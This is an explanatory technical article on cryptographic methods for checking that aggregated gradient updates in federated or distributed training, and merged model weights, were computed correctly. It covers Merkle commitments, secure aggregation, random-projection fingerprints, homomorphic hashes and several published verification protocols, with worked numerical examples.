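# Verifying merged model weights and aggregated gradient updates in distributed AI training

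## What is combined in distributed training and what a check must show

Distributed training means training one neural network on many machines, sometimes with different owners. Each machine processes its share of the data and produces a long list of numbers, and a program then combines the lists into one. Model merging is a related practice that combines several trained models of the same architecture into a single model. People who rely on the result usually see the combined numbers and little of what went into them. Verifying the combination means establishing, from that limited view, that whoever computed it did the arithmetic correctly.

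The settings for distributed training vary. Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data*, wanted to train a phone keyboard's next-word predictor on text messages that stay on the phones. Rajabi and Toorani (2026), in *Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning on Clinical EEG Data*, designed a system for hospitals that want to train a shared model on brain-wave recordings they cannot pool. At the Thai company KBTG Labs, Lertpiya, Khamnuansin and colleagues (2026), in *THaLLE-ThaiLLM*, merged 8-billion-parameter language models to get one model that handles both Thai and finance.

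### Gradients, pseudo-gradients and merged weights

A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable parameters, called weights. Training uses a loss, a number that measures how badly the network does on some examples. The gradient of the loss lists, for each weight, the rate at which the loss changes as that weight increases. A training step moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

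In data-parallel training, every machine holds a copy of the same weights and computes a gradient on its own batch of examples. The machines then average their gradients and apply the same update to every copy. Bonawitz and colleagues show that, in exact arithmetic, the gradient over a large batch equals the average of the gradients over its parts, weighted by the number of examples in each. Suppose one machine computes 0.2 for one entry of the gradient from 300 examples, and another computes 0.6 for the same entry from 100 examples. The combined entry is (300 × 0.2 + 100 × 0.6) / 400 = 0.3, the same value one machine would compute from all 400 examples.

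Federated learning applies the same idea to data that must stay where it is, on phones or in hospitals. In its standard method, Federated Averaging, each participant takes several training steps locally before sending anything. DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication training) applies this method to language models trained on groups of processors, with only slow links between the groups. Each group trains for many steps and then sends the total change in its weights, known as a pseudo-gradient. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (Horoi, Thérien and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard set-up of eight workers that each take 30 local steps between exchanges, which cuts the number of exchanges roughly thirtyfold.

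The sign of a pseudo-gradient depends on convention. Horoi and colleagues subtract the starting weights from the trained ones and add the average change to the model. *SNOO* (2025), a study of the same family of optimisers, subtracts the trained weights from the starting ones and then subtracts the average difference from the model. A verifier must know which convention applies, because a correct sum applied with the wrong sign moves the model backwards.

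Merging uses the same kind of difference. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, defined a task vector as a fine-tuned model's weights minus the weights of the model it started from. Adding task vectors to the starting weights can give one model several skills. On eight image-classification tasks, their best merged model kept an average of 91.2% of the accuracy of eight specialist models.

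Write θ₀ for the base weights, θ₁ to θₙ for the weights of n models trained from that base, and λ₁ to λₙ for the coefficients someone has chosen. The merged weights θ′ are

θ′ = θ₀ + λ₁(θ₁ − θ₀) + λ₂(θ₂ − θ₀) + … + λₙ(θₙ − θ₀).

For a round of distributed training, let θ be the current shared weights, Δᵢ the pseudo-gradient from worker i, pᵢ that worker's share of the average and η the step size. The new weights are

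θ′ = θ + η(p₁Δ₁ + p₂Δ₂ + … + pₙΔₙ).

Since Δᵢ is worker i's trained weights minus θ, these are the same formula, with λᵢ = ηpᵢ. Horoi and colleagues draw this correspondence and treat DiLoCo as merging repeated over many rounds. One method for checking weighted sums can therefore serve both practices. DiLoCo normally adds momentum, a running memory of earlier averages, but applies it after the workers have formed the average, so anyone who has the sequence of averages can recompute the momentum step.

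The combining rule includes the coefficients and the base, and changing either can change the result. Suppose a single weight is 10 in the base model and 12 and 11 in two fine-tuned models. With coefficients of one half each, the merged value is 10 + 1 + 0.5 = 11.5, the plain average of 12 and 11. The base has no effect on the result when the coefficients add up to one, as in the equal-weight merging used by Lertpiya and colleagues. With both coefficients at 1, the merged value is 10 + 2 + 1 = 13, but a combiner who started from a base value of 9 without disclosing it would get 14. Some merging methods and some robust aggregation rules, such as the median, do not fit the weighted-sum formula and are harder to check.

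### Contributors, combiners and verifiers

All these settings have three roles. A contributor supplies an update or a set of weights. The combiner computes the merged weights or the aggregate, which is a single vector representing many updates. It may be a server, a group of machines that pass partial sums to one another, or a person with a laptop. The verifier checks the combiner's result. *Towards Verifiable Federated Learning* (Zhang and Yu, 2022), a survey of the federated case, defines verifiability as one party's ability to prove to the others that it performed its task correctly. When the server's sum is in question, the server must prove that the sum is correct, and every contributor is a verifier. Auditors and regulators may also want to check it.

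Verifiers need special methods mainly because they often lack the inputs to the merge. Lertpiya and colleagues point out that merging runs on hardware without graphics processors, so a verifier with all the inputs could simply merge the models again and compare the results.

Federated learning exists to protect privacy, but updates can leak the data they were computed from. Bonawitz and colleagues give the example of a keyboard model with a parameter for each word in its vocabulary. The gradient for that parameter is non-zero only if the user typed the word, so anyone who reads a single user's update can list the words she typed recently. For commercial reasons, a company may likewise be willing to release a merged model but not the specialist model that went into it.

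The size of the models also makes checking harder. A model of 8 billion weights at two bytes each takes 16 gigabytes, so merging three such models means moving 48 gigabytes of inputs before any checking starts. For this reason, *OVIG* (2026), a protocol that uses a blockchain to verify training, keeps models and datasets off the chain and publishes only short values that identify them.

### Four claims that are easy to confuse

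Suppose three contributors send the numbers 4, 7 and 1, and the stated rule is a plain average, so the correct answer is 4. The table lists four claims about the published answer that someone might want to check, and a way each could be false.

| Claim | Example of a failure | Published average |
|---|---|---|
| The inputs were the ones the contributors committed to | The combiner uses 10 in place of 7 | 5 |
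| The combiner included all of them | The combiner leaves out the 1 | 5.5 |
| The combiner followed the stated rule | The combiner counts the 7 twice | 4.75 |
| The contributors made their inputs honestly | The third contributor sends 31 in place of 1 | 14 |

In the last row, the combiner correctly averaged 4, 7 and 31 to get 14. A check of the combination can therefore show at most that the combiner used the submitted inputs, included all of them and followed the rule, not whether the inputs were any good.

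Completeness is easy to overlook, because a check may depend on a list of contributors that the combiner supplies. Rajabi and Toorani's system has this limit, which they acknowledge. An independent helper adds up short check values from the hospitals, and the hospitals compare the total with the server's aggregate. But the server tells the helper which hospitals took part. If the server leaves a hospital out of both the list and the aggregate, the check still passes. To detect omissions, a verifier needs a list of contributors from another source, or at least a way for each contributor to confirm that it is on the list.

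Checking that contributors submit honest inputs is a separate field of work. Zhang and Yu report that research on checking the server commonly assumes that contributors upload their true updates, while research on checking contributors commonly assumes that the server follows the protocol. Methods for checking contributors include secure hardware, reputation scores and tests of whether an update makes the model worse. A contributor can also misreport the size of its dataset. In the earlier case, where the two contributors had 300 and 100 examples, the first could report 3,000, and the combined entry would fall from 0.3 to about 0.21 even though the combiner divided correctly.

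The distinction still applies when a verifier can see everything. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) released a language model together with its training data and a tool that lets anyone repeat any training step. They say that such an audit does not remove biases from the model. It gives the auditor certainty about how the model was produced.

### Commitments and Merkle trees

A verifier can check that the combiner used the right inputs only if those inputs were fixed before they were combined. A commitment fixes them, usually with a cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256, which turns data of any length into a 32-byte value. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different pieces of data with the same SHA-256 value, so a contributor who publishes the hash of its weights cannot present different weights later. If an outsider might guess the data, the contributor hashes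 a secret random value along with it so the outsider cannot confirm the guess.

With a single hash over 16 gigabytes, checking any part of the data means fetching all of it. A Merkle tree avoids this. The contributor cuts the data into chunks and hashes each one to get the leaves of the tree. It then hashes the leaves in pairs, hashes the results in pairs, and continues until one value remains. This value, the root, is the commitment.

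To open one chunk later, the contributor sends the chunk and the neighbouring hash at each level. The verifier hashes the chunk, combines the result with the first neighbour, hashes again, and continues up the tree. It accepts the chunk if the final hash matches the published root. *TensorCommitments* (2026), a paper on checking language-model outputs, describes this procedure level by level. The number of neighbours grows only logarithmically with the number of chunks. A 16-gigabyte model split into one-megabyte chunks has about 16,000 leaves, so an opening needs 14 hashes, or 448 bytes in addition to the chunk.

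The formal definition in *PrivaDE* (2025), a protocol for data marketplaces, has each leaf hash cover the chunk's position as well as its content, so that nobody can move a genuine chunk elsewhere. It also tags leaves and inner nodes differently, so that an inner value cannot pass as a piece of data. *TAO* (2025), a protocol for verifying neural network computations, sorts the weight tensors (the arrays that hold the weights) by name and hashes the raw bytes of each together with its number format and shape. Two people with the same model then get the same root, provided they store it in the same format.

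A Merkle root fixes the inputs but does not show where they came from, so a contributor can commit to a poisoned update as easily as to a good one. Ordinary hashes also cannot be added, so nobody can compute the root of the sum of three updates from their individual roots. Linear fingerprints are short values that can be added this way, so the sum of the updates' fingerprints is the fingerprint of their sum.

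### Adding numbers that nobody may see

Secure aggregation lets a server learn the sum of the contributors' updates without learning any single update. In the basic version that Bonawitz and colleagues describe, each pair of contributors agrees on a random number, called the mask. One adds it to its update and the other subtracts it. All arithmetic is modulo a fixed number, so totals wrap round like the hours on a clock.

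Contributors A, B and C again have the inputs 4, 7 and 1, and they work modulo 100. A and B agree on the mask 31, A and C on 58, and B and C on 76.

- A sends 4 + 31 + 58 = 93.
- B sends 7 − 31 + 76 = 52.
- C sends 1 − 58 − 76 = −133, which is 67 modulo 100.

The server adds 93, 52 and 67 and gets 212, which is 12 modulo 100. Each mask was added once and subtracted once, so only 4 + 7 + 1 remains. Each individual message looks like a random number between 0 and 99. A real protocol does this for every entry of a vector, which may have millions of entries.

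When a phone loses its connection, its missing message leaves masks in the total. If C drops out, the server holds 93 + 52, or 45 modulo 100, which still includes the masks 58 and 76. Bonawitz and colleagues therefore have contributors split the secrets behind their masks into shares and exchange them beforehand. If enough contributors remain, they can together rebuild C's masks, which the server subtracts to get 11, the sum of 4 and 7. However, a server that had received C's message could report C as missing, collect the shares and remove the masks from the message. To prevent this, each update also gets a second, private mask. For any one contributor, the survivors release shares of either the pairwise masks or the private mask, never both.

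All of this protects the inputs, but it does not let A check whether 12 is the right total. A knows only its own 4 and its own two masks, so if the server announced 15, A could not tell that it was wrong. The correctness guarantee in the 2016 paper applies only when all parties are honest, and the paper's analysis of a lying server concerns what the server could learn. Secure aggregation makes checking harder, because a verifier no longer has the separate updates to add up.

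### Rounding and the order of addition

The masks above work on whole numbers, as *Federated Learning with Autotuned Communication-Efficient Secure Aggregation* (2019) notes, but model updates consist of fractions. Computers normally store fractions in floating point, a binary form of scientific notation with a limited number of digits. After each addition, they round to the nearest number they can store, so the order of the additions can change the answer.

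The standard 32-bit format keeps 24 binary digits. Near 100,000,000 the numbers that it can store lie 8 apart, and 100,000,001 is not among them. In this arithmetic

(100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0,

because the 1 disappears in the rounding. Change the order, and

(100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1.

Training on many machines constantly changes the order in which numbers are added. Donaghy and colleagues explain that a graphics processor may split a sum over thousands of parallel lanes, while an ordinary processor adds from one end to the other. Rhyner, Gao and colleagues (2026) report in *CertiSum* that, between machines, the communication software chooses the order based on the message size, the number of processors and the network layout. When they split an 8-billion-parameter model over four processors instead of two, with everything else the same, some of its predictions changed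 before any training. *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications* (2024) describes deep learning's sensitivity to such effects as sometimes extreme.

Two honest combiners can add the same inputs and get results that differ in the last digits. Even a one-bit difference gives an entirely different hash, so a verifier cannot conclude from a mismatch that a combiner cheated.

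Fixed-point encoding removes the problem for sums. The contributors agree on a scale, multiply every fraction by it and round to a whole number. If the scale is 1,000, then 0.125 becomes 125 and −0.04 becomes −40. Whole numbers add up to the same total in any order, and they suit the modular arithmetic of secure aggregation. The modulus must be large enough that the true total never wraps round. Rajabi and Toorani encode each entry as a whole number of at most 2²² (4,194,304) and work modulo 2³² (4,294,967,296). Their largest experiment had 70 contributors, whose total can reach 293,601,280, well below the modulus. These settings allow up to 1,023 contributors, and a finer scale would allow fewer.

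The encoding reduces accuracy. Rounding shifts each entry by up to half a unit, so a sum over 70 contributors can be off by up to 35 units. Contributors also have to clip values outside the agreed range, which can introduce more error than rounding. An exact check of the total verifies the sum of these encoded values, not the sum of the original ones.

If the combiner keeps using floating point, it can add in one fixed order on all hardware, as Donaghy and colleagues do. Rhyner and colleagues instead add without intermediate rounding, so every order gives the same bits. A verifier can also accept any result within a small tolerance of its own result. This is simpler, but it lets the combiner alter the result freely within that tolerance.

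## Mathematical guarantees for weighted sums

Fixed-point encoding makes the sum of the updates exact, so a verifier can use linear fingerprints to check a claimed sum without seeing the individual updates.

### The random-projection check

This check derives from one that Rūsiņš Freivalds published in 1977, which tests whether two n × n matrices A and B multiply to give a claimed result C. Recomputing the product by the schoolbook method takes n³ multiplications. Freivalds's check instead picks a random vector r and compares A(Br) with Cr, which takes only 3n² multiplications. If C is wrong, the two results rarely match. A weighted sum of updates is also a matrix product, of a matrix whose columns are the updates and a vector of their coefficients.

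For updates with m entries, the contributors agree on a prime p and draw a random vector r of m whole numbers between 0 and p − 1. In practice they share a short random seed and expand it into r. The fingerprint of an update x is

F(x) = r₁x₁ + r₂x₂ + … + rₘxₘ (mod p).

Multiplying out the brackets gives F(x + y) = F(x) + F(y), and F(ax) = aF(x) for any whole number a.

With p = 101 and r = (3, 5, 7), one contributor's update (2, 1, 4) has the fingerprint 6 + 5 + 28 = 39, and another's update (5, 0, 3) has the fingerprint 15 + 0 + 21 = 36. The fingerprints add up to 75. The true sum of the updates, (7, 1, 7), has the fingerprint 21 + 5 + 49 = 75, so it passes. If the combiner publishes (7, 2, 7) instead, the fingerprint is 21 + 10 + 49 = 80, and the verifier rejects it.

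To see how often a wrong sum escapes, let e be the published sum minus the true one. By linearity, the published sum passes exactly when F(e) = 0. If the sum is wrong, at least one entry of e is non-zero modulo p. Call it eⱼ, and fix all the entries of r except rⱼ. The condition F(e) = 0 then reads

rⱼeⱼ = −(the sum of the other products rᵢeᵢ) (mod p).

Since p is prime, eⱼ has an inverse modulo p, so exactly one of the p possible values of rⱼ satisfies the equation. The contributors drew rⱼ at random and independently of e, so the error goes undetected with probability 1/p, which is 1/101 here.

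The chance that an error escapes detection does not depend on the vector's length. The check catches a change to one weight among 8 billion as reliably as the replacement of the whole model. A prime of 101 is convenient for calculations by hand, while a prime near 2⁶¹ lowers the chance of escape to about 4 × 10⁻¹⁹. The modulus must be prime. Modulo 100, for example, an error of 50 in a single entry would escape whenever the matching entry of r was even, which happens half the time.

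The proof also requires e to be independent of r. A combiner who knows that r = (3, 5, 7) can add 5 to the first entry and subtract 3 from the second, because 3 × 5 − 5 × 3 = 0. It then publishes (12, −2, 7), whose fingerprint is 36 − 10 + 49 = 75, and the check passes. In general, a combiner who knows r can set all but one of the entries freely and choose the last to make the fingerprint match. So r must stay hidden until the combiner has committed to its answer. The contributors' fingerprints also need protection, usually by signatures, because a combiner who could rewrite them could make them match any sum.

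### Homomorphic hashes

A homomorphic hash removes the need for a secret r. It uses a group, a set of elements that can be multiplied together, whose number of elements is a large prime q. Everyone knows m elements of the group, called generators, and the hash of x is

H(x) = g₁^x₁ · g₂^x₂ · … · gₘ^xₘ.

Multiplying two hashes adds the exponents, so H(x) · H(y) = H(x + y). A verifier multiplies the contributors' hashes and compares the product with the hash of the published sum.

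A tiny group shows the arithmetic. Work modulo 23 with generators 2 and 3, whose powers repeat after 11 steps, so that exponents count modulo 11. Keep only the first two entries of the earlier updates:

- H(2, 1) = 2² × 3 = 12.
- H(5, 0) = 2⁵ = 32, which is 9 modulo 23.
- Their product is 108, or 16 modulo 23.
- The true sum gives H(7, 1) = 2⁷ × 3 = 384, also 16 modulo 23.
- The false sum gives H(7, 2) = 2, and fails.

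The security depends on the difficulty of the discrete logarithm problem, which is to find k from g and gᵏ. In this small group, anyone can find by trial that 3 = 2⁸. The vectors (8, 0) and (0, 1) therefore have the same hash, and a combiner could swap one for the other. Writing 3 as 2⁸ also shows the link with random projection, because the hash of x becomes 2 raised to the power x₁ + 8x₂. A homomorphic hash is a linear fingerprint in the exponent, with a vector r that nobody knows, not even the contributors.

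In a large group nobody knows a practical way to find collisions with ordinary computers, and the reason is a reduction. Suppose Alice has a program that finds them, and she wants the k for which h = gᵏ. She draws random numbers aᵢ and bᵢ, builds the generators gᵢ = g^aᵢ · h^bᵢ, and gives them to the program. It returns two vectors with the same hash and difference e. Their hashes cancel to leave

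g^(a₁e₁ + … + aₘeₘ) · h^(b₁e₁ + … + bₘeₘ) = 1,

so k = −(a₁e₁ + … + aₘeₘ) / (b₁e₁ + … + bₘeₘ) modulo q. Alice fails only if the denominator is zero. The random aᵢ conceal the bᵢ from the program, so this has probability 1/q, by the same argument as for the fingerprint. A fast collision finder would thus be a fast discrete-logarithm solver.

Whoever creates the generators must not know how they are related. *Communication-Efficient and Privacy-Preserving Verifiable Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2023) describes a scheme in which a trusted third party issues them. If this party built each generator as a known power of a common element, it would know r and could forge. Protocol designers can avoid relying on this party by deriving the generators from a public text with an ordinary hash function.

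### Small input spaces and Pedersen commitments

A homomorphic hash always gives the same output for the same input, so an observer who can list the likely values of an update, whatever its length, can hash each one and look for a match. For example, suppose the observer knows that an update has one entry, which is either 0 or 1. The hash is then either 1 or g₁, so the observer can tell which entry was hashed.

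Pedersen commitments add a random number to prevent this. The contributor draws a secret s between 0 and q − 1 and publishes

C(x, s) = h^s · g₁^x₁ · … · gₘ^xₘ,

where h is one more public generator. For every possible x there is exactly one s that produces the published value, so the value alone gives no information about x, however much computing power the observer has. The contributor still cannot open it to a different x without solving a discrete logarithm.

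The commitments remain additive, so their product is a commitment to the sum of the updates, with the sum of the secrets s as its random number. To check a total, the verifier therefore also needs the sum of the secrets, which secure aggregation can compute if each contributor includes its secret as one extra entry. The 2023 scheme achieves the same goal by having each contributor hash its masked update, which looks random, instead of the update itself.

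### VeriFL, message by message

VeriFL, which Xiaojie Guo and colleagues published in 2020, added a homomorphic hash to secure aggregation. An earlier scheme, VerifyNet, required contributors to exchange verification data that grew with the length of the update, whereas VeriFL's hash is the same size for any update. Each contributor committed to the hash of its update before the server announced the total, then revealed the hash so that everyone could multiply the hashes together and compare the product with the hash of the total.

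The opened hashes were deterministic functions of private updates. Guo (2022), in *Fixing Issues and Achieving Maliciously Secure Verifiable Aggregation in “VeriFL”*, reported that an adversary could therefore use them to guess an honest contributor's update if that update had only a few possible values. The privacy proof failed for the same reason. In the repaired protocol, contributors hash masked updates. Each round of training goes as follows.

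1. Each contributor sends the server two signed public keys, one for encrypting messages to other contributors and one for generating pairwise masks. The server forwards the keys.
2. Each contributor draws a seed for its private mask. It sends a commitment to this seed and a commitment to the secret key behind its pairwise masks. It also splits both secrets into shares and encrypts one share for every other contributor.
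3. Each contributor adds the masks to its update and sends the masked update with a signed homomorphic hash of it. The server adds the masked updates and returns the masked total with everyone's signed hashes.
4. Each contributor signs a summary of the hashes, keys and commitments it has received, and the server passes the signatures on.
5. Each contributor continues only if at least t contributors signed the same summary. It then reveals its seed and the shares needed to rebuild missing secrets.
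6. Each contributor compares the revealed secrets with the commitments from step 2 and subtracts the masks from the masked total.

To verify the round, a contributor multiplies the signed hashes from step 3 and compares the product with the hash of the masked total. The commitments force dishonest contributors to fix the sum of their own inputs before they can learn the aggregate.

Hashing is slow, so the contributor may postpone the check and verify several rounds together. It draws a random coefficient for each round, computes the weighted sum of the masked totals and hashes the result once. It then compares this hash with the contributors' hashes, combined using the same coefficients. This again uses random projection, now across rounds. A batch with a wrong total passes with probability at most 1/q, apart from the negligible chance of a hash collision.

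Guo proves that the protocol withstands a dishonest server helped by fewer than min(t, 2t − N) dishonest contributors out of N. The term 2t − N comes from step 5, because any two groups of t signers share at least that many members. If fewer than 2t − N contributors are dishonest, at least one honest contributor belongs to both groups, and it would not have signed two different summaries. With 100 contributors, the protocol tolerates 33 dishonest ones at a threshold of 67, but only one at a threshold of 51. The round stops if fewer than t contributors remain, so a higher threshold allows fewer of them to drop out.

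The guarantee does not cover poisoned updates or inputs crafted to make the total wrap around the modulus. Guo suggests range proofs to guard against wraparound, with some loss of efficiency.

### Two servers with linear tags

For each entry, a random projection needs one multiplication, while a homomorphic hash needs an exponentiation, which takes much more computation. The difficulty is keeping r secret from the combiner. In *Verifiable Secure Aggregation via Dual Servers with Linear Tags in Federated Learning*, Zhou (2026) splits the combiner's job between two servers that must not collude. A computation server handles the updates, and a verification server handles the fingerprints, which Zhou calls tags.

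During setup, each server sends every contributor half of a key. The contributors join the halves and use the result with the round number to generate r, so neither server can compute r alone. Each contributor also agrees on a separate key with each server, and each server gives all the contributors another key for masking results. If training starts from random weights, the contributors generate them from two seeds, one from each server, so that neither server can choose the starting model. A round then takes four steps. This example reuses the earlier tags, 39 and 36, modulo 101.

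1. Each contributor masks its update with random numbers that the verification server can regenerate, and sends the masked update to the computation server. It masks its tag with a random number that the computation server can regenerate, and sends the masked tag to the verification server. With tag masks of 60 and 17, the verification server receives 39 − 60 = 80 and 36 − 17 = 19.
2. The servers exchange lists of the contributors they have heard from and keep those on both lists.
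3. The computation server adds the tag masks to get 77, subtracts a fresh mask of 50 that only it and the contributors know, and sends 27 to the verification server. The verification server computes 80 + 19 + 27 = 25. The servers do the same for the updates with their roles exchanged, which leaves the computation server with the true total under a mask that it does not know.
4. Each contributor downloads the masked total from the computation server and the masked tag from the verification server. It removes both masks, recovers 25 + 50 = 75, and checks that this equals the fingerprint of the total.

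Each server thus supplies the value used to check the other. Zhou's theorem bounds the chance of a successful forgery by max(1/R_b, 1/R_w), where R_b is the modulus for the tags and R_w is the modulus for the updates. The implementation uses the smallest prime above 2⁶⁰ for both, which gives a bound of about 9 × 10⁻¹⁹.

The proof of this theorem assumes that a dishonest server guesses at random. A computation server could instead add an error of its choice to the masked total without learning the total. The earlier argument covers this attack because the server does not know r. Zhou excludes zero from the entries of r, so the server's chance of escaping detection is at most 1/(R_b − 1), practically the same bound. This bound holds only if the error is non-zero modulo R_b. Zhou allows the tag modulus R_b to differ from the update modulus R_w, but if R_b were much smaller than R_w, the server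 could add R_b to one weight without changing the tag. R_b should therefore be at least as large as R_w, as it is in the implementation.

If the two servers collude, they can reconstruct r and every private update. *Repurposing Backdoors for Good* (2026) calls non-collusion between servers a strong trust assumption. Zhou replies that operators can choose different cloud providers or countries, whose conflicting interests and contracts discourage collusion. But even if the servers don't collude, any contributor can remove the protection against forgery by giving the computation server the key to r, which every contributor holds. The other contributors' updates would still stay private.

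Zhou tested the scheme with 1,000 contributors, of whom 5% dropped out. For updates of 20,000 entries, making an 8-byte tag took 8.2 milliseconds and checking the total took 9.5. At 80,000 entries, the times rose to 32 and 38 milliseconds. Zhou reports that contributors' computation was about seven times faster than in OPSA, a scheme that relies on secure hardware. The OPSA figures come from its own paper, so part of the difference may be due to different machines.

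### Revealing the random vector late, and other designs

The contributors can also let the combiner know r, as long as it learns r too late to use it. *EIFL* (Liao, Li and Wang, 2026) takes this approach with one server. The server adds the masked updates and sends the masked total to the contributors, who hash it with SHA-256 and expand the hash into r. Each contributor then computes the fingerprint of its own update, masks it, signs it and sends it through the server. After removing the masks from both, the contributors compare the sum of the fingerprints with the fingerprint of the total. Any change the server makes to the total produces a completely different r.

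Under this design, the server can test many forgeries in private. It knows the correct masked total, so it can invent a false one, derive the matching r and check whether the error would go undetected. If not, it tries another. When the arithmetic is modulo a prime p, each attempt succeeds with probability 1/p, so the server needs about p attempts regardless of the vector's length. Liao and colleagues' estimate, that a forger would have to search the entire space of possible vectors, is therefore too high. With a prime of 101, the server would find a forgery almost immediately, and with a 32-bit prime it would need about four billion attempts. If r were secret, the server would have to publish each guess and risk detection. EIFL therefore needs a larger modulus than a secret-vector scheme for the same confidence.

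The check adds little computation to secure aggregation. With 100 contributors and 100,000 entries, it takes roughly 0.17 of the 8.8 seconds each contributor spends computing. The overhead is higher when a contributor leaves after sending its update but before sending its fingerprint, because the server must then send that contributor's full masked update to all the others so that they can subtract it. Across three image datasets, accuracy was between 0.2 and 1.7 percentage points lower than with ordinary federated averaging, which Liao and colleagues attribute mainly to their 16-bit encoding.

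Buyukates, So and colleagues (2024) kept the homomorphic hash in their protocol LightVeriFL and reduced the work needed to handle dropouts. Earlier protocols rebuilt each missing contributor's hash separately, and this work could grow with the square of the number of contributors. In LightVeriFL, the server recovers the combined hash of all the missing contributors in one step. Contributors can also check several rounds in one batch, as in VeriFL.

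Homomorphic authenticators are signatures that a server can combine into one valid signature on the sum of the signed vectors. Unlike a fingerprint alone, they also identify who contributed. In *Verifiability and Privacy in Federated Learning through Context-Hiding Multi-Key Homomorphic Authenticators* (Bottoni, Zizzo and colleagues, 2025), each contributor registers a public key and signs its update in blocks. A verifier checks the combined signature against the keys of the listed contributors. A server that injects an extra update cannot sign it on behalf of anyone registered. Each contributor can also check that it is listed, which helps with the completeness problem. A trusted party creates the public parameters and can then go offline.

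Bottoni and colleagues also tested how coarse the fixed-point encoding could be before accuracy suffered. Four decimal places preserved accuracy on their three image datasets. With two, accuracy on CIFAR, a set of small colour photographs, fell from 79% to 10%, the level of random guessing among ten classes.

Two further designs from 2026 let a contributor send one message and leave. In *FOVA* (Zhu, Gong and colleagues, 2026), contributors use Paillier encryption, in which multiplying encrypted numbers produces an encryption of the sum of the original numbers. The server learns neither the updates nor their total. Zhu and colleagues define authenticity for rounds in which every contributor takes part. They have to relax that definition when contributors drop out, because nobody can distinguish a contributor who left from one the server ignored.

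In *SealAgg* (Gao, Yu and colleagues, 2026), each contributor computes two hidden random projections of its update and places them inside the update before encrypting it, along with a value that ties the update to its context. Three servers share the work of summing these extra entries with the weights, and they do the checking themselves. Contributors can therefore disconnect, but they have to rely on the servers for the result of the check.

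| Protocol | Trust assumptions | Vector sizes and measured costs | Dropouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| LightVeriFL, Buyukates and colleagues | The single server may be dishonest | Hashes and commitments have a constant length for any model size | The server recovers the combined hash of missing contributors in one step |
| Homomorphic authenticators, Bottoni and colleagues | Trusted setup and a public key registry; the server may be dishonest | 1 million weights: 2.8 s to sign, about 10 ms to verify; 0.28 KB per block, ten blocks | A possible extension |
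| FOVA, Zhu and colleagues | The server may be dishonest | Up to three orders of magnitude faster than the closest earlier protocols | Weaker authenticity when contributors leave |
| SealAgg, Gao and colleagues | Three servers with different roles | Checking is a small part of the total cost | Contributors may leave after uploading |
| EIFL, Liao and colleagues | Contributors follow the protocol; the server may be dishonest | 100,000 entries, 100 contributors: about 0.17 s and 7.8 KB per contributor for the check | The server resends missing contributors' masked updates |

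The overheads are not directly comparable because the tests differ in hardware, vector length and what they count. Bottoni and colleagues, for example, leave out the overhead of secure aggregation itself.

### Checking a merge with public coefficients

Model merging usually uses fractional coefficients, and the combiner has to round the result. Modular arithmetic handles both the fractions and the rounding once the parties write the merge in whole numbers.

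Let W₀ be the encoded weights of the base model and W₁ to Wₙ those of the fine-tuned models. The parties publish each coefficient as an exact fraction aᵢ/D with a common denominator D. An exact fraction matters because a computer cannot store a value such as 0.3 exactly in binary, and two programs may use slightly different approximations. Multiplying the merging formula by D removes the fractions and gives the total

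T = (D − a₁ − … − aₙ)W₀ + a₁W₁ + … + aₙWₙ.

The combiner divides each entry of T by D and rounds down to get the merged weights M. The part left over is the remainder ρ, a vector whose entries lie between 0 and D − 1. Therefore DM + ρ = T, and by linearity

D·F(M) + F(ρ) = (D − a₁ − … − aₙ)F(W₀) + a₁F(W₁) + … + aₙF(Wₙ) (mod p).

A verifier can check this equation using M, the public base model, and the fingerprints of the other models and the remainder ρ. The combiner must commit to both M and ρ before anyone reveals r. Otherwise, it could adjust either one to make the fingerprints match. If the combiner secretly uses a different base model, the equation fails unless the coefficients add up to one, in which case the base cancels out.

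Suppose the two earlier vectors are models, with coefficients 2/3 and 1/3. Then D = 3, and T = 2 × (2, 1, 4) + (5, 0, 3) = (9, 2, 11). Dividing by 3 and rounding down gives M = (3, 0, 3), with remainder ρ = (0, 2, 2). With r = (3, 5, 7), the models' fingerprints are 39 and 36, and their weighted sum is 2 × 39 + 36 = 114. The fingerprints of M and ρ are 30 and 24, which give the same total, 3 × 30 + 24 = 114.

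The verifier must also check the size of the remainder. A combiner could publish the false merge (3, 1, 3), with fingerprint 35, and commit to the remainder (0, −1, 2), with fingerprint 9. The equation still holds, since 3 × 35 + 9 = 114. The verifier can catch the false merge only by checking that each entry of the remainder lies between 0 and 2, which −1 does not. Without this rule, a large enough remainder could make any merged model pass. If the combiner publishes the remainder ρ, anyone can check its entries, but this reveals the exact total before rounding. If ρ has to stay private, the combiner needs a range proof for it.

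Overflow needs a similar bound. The equation holds modulo p, so an error that is an exact multiple of p would go unnoticed. If every encoded weight, including those in M, lies between −B and B, no entry of DM + ρ − T can exceed

(D + |D − a₁ − … − aₙ| + |a₁| + … + |aₙ|)B + D

in size. Choosing p above this value rules out wrap-around. Consider three models with coefficients 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, written with D = 1,000. If the weights lie between −8 and 8 and the scale is 2²⁴, then B = 2²⁷ and the bound is about 2.7 × 10¹¹, far below a prime near 2⁶¹.

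Language models often store weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit floating-point format with 8 significant binary digits. A scale of 2²⁴ represents every such weight exactly if its magnitude is at least 2⁻¹⁷ (about 0.000008). Smaller weights may need rounding. The combiner can publish M in whole numbers and let others convert it to bfloat16. Conversion treats each weight separately, so everyone who uses the same rounding rule gets the same result.

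Homomorphic hashes fit merging particularly well. A model owner publishes H(Wᵢ) once, and anyone can later use it to check any merge that includes the model, with any coefficients, by testing

H(M)^D · H(ρ) = H(W₀)^(D − a₁ − … − aₙ) · H(W₁)^a₁ · … · H(Wₙ)^aₙ.

The published hash is also the owner's commitment, so no one needs to show that a fingerprint and a Merkle root refer to the same weights. If a fine-tuned model differs from a public base in only a few guessable ways, the owner should use a Pedersen commitment instead.

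The arithmetic grows in proportion to the number of weights. At Zhou's rate of about 0.4 microseconds per entry, a random-projection fingerprint of an 8-billion-weight model would take about 54 minutes on one processor core. Signing the same model at the rate that Bottoni and colleagues measured would take about six hours on their 32-core virtual machine. Both times are extrapolations, the first from vectors of 80,000 entries and the second from vectors of a million weights. A verifier who accepts a weaker guarantee can reduce the work by checking only a sample of the checkpoint's blocks.

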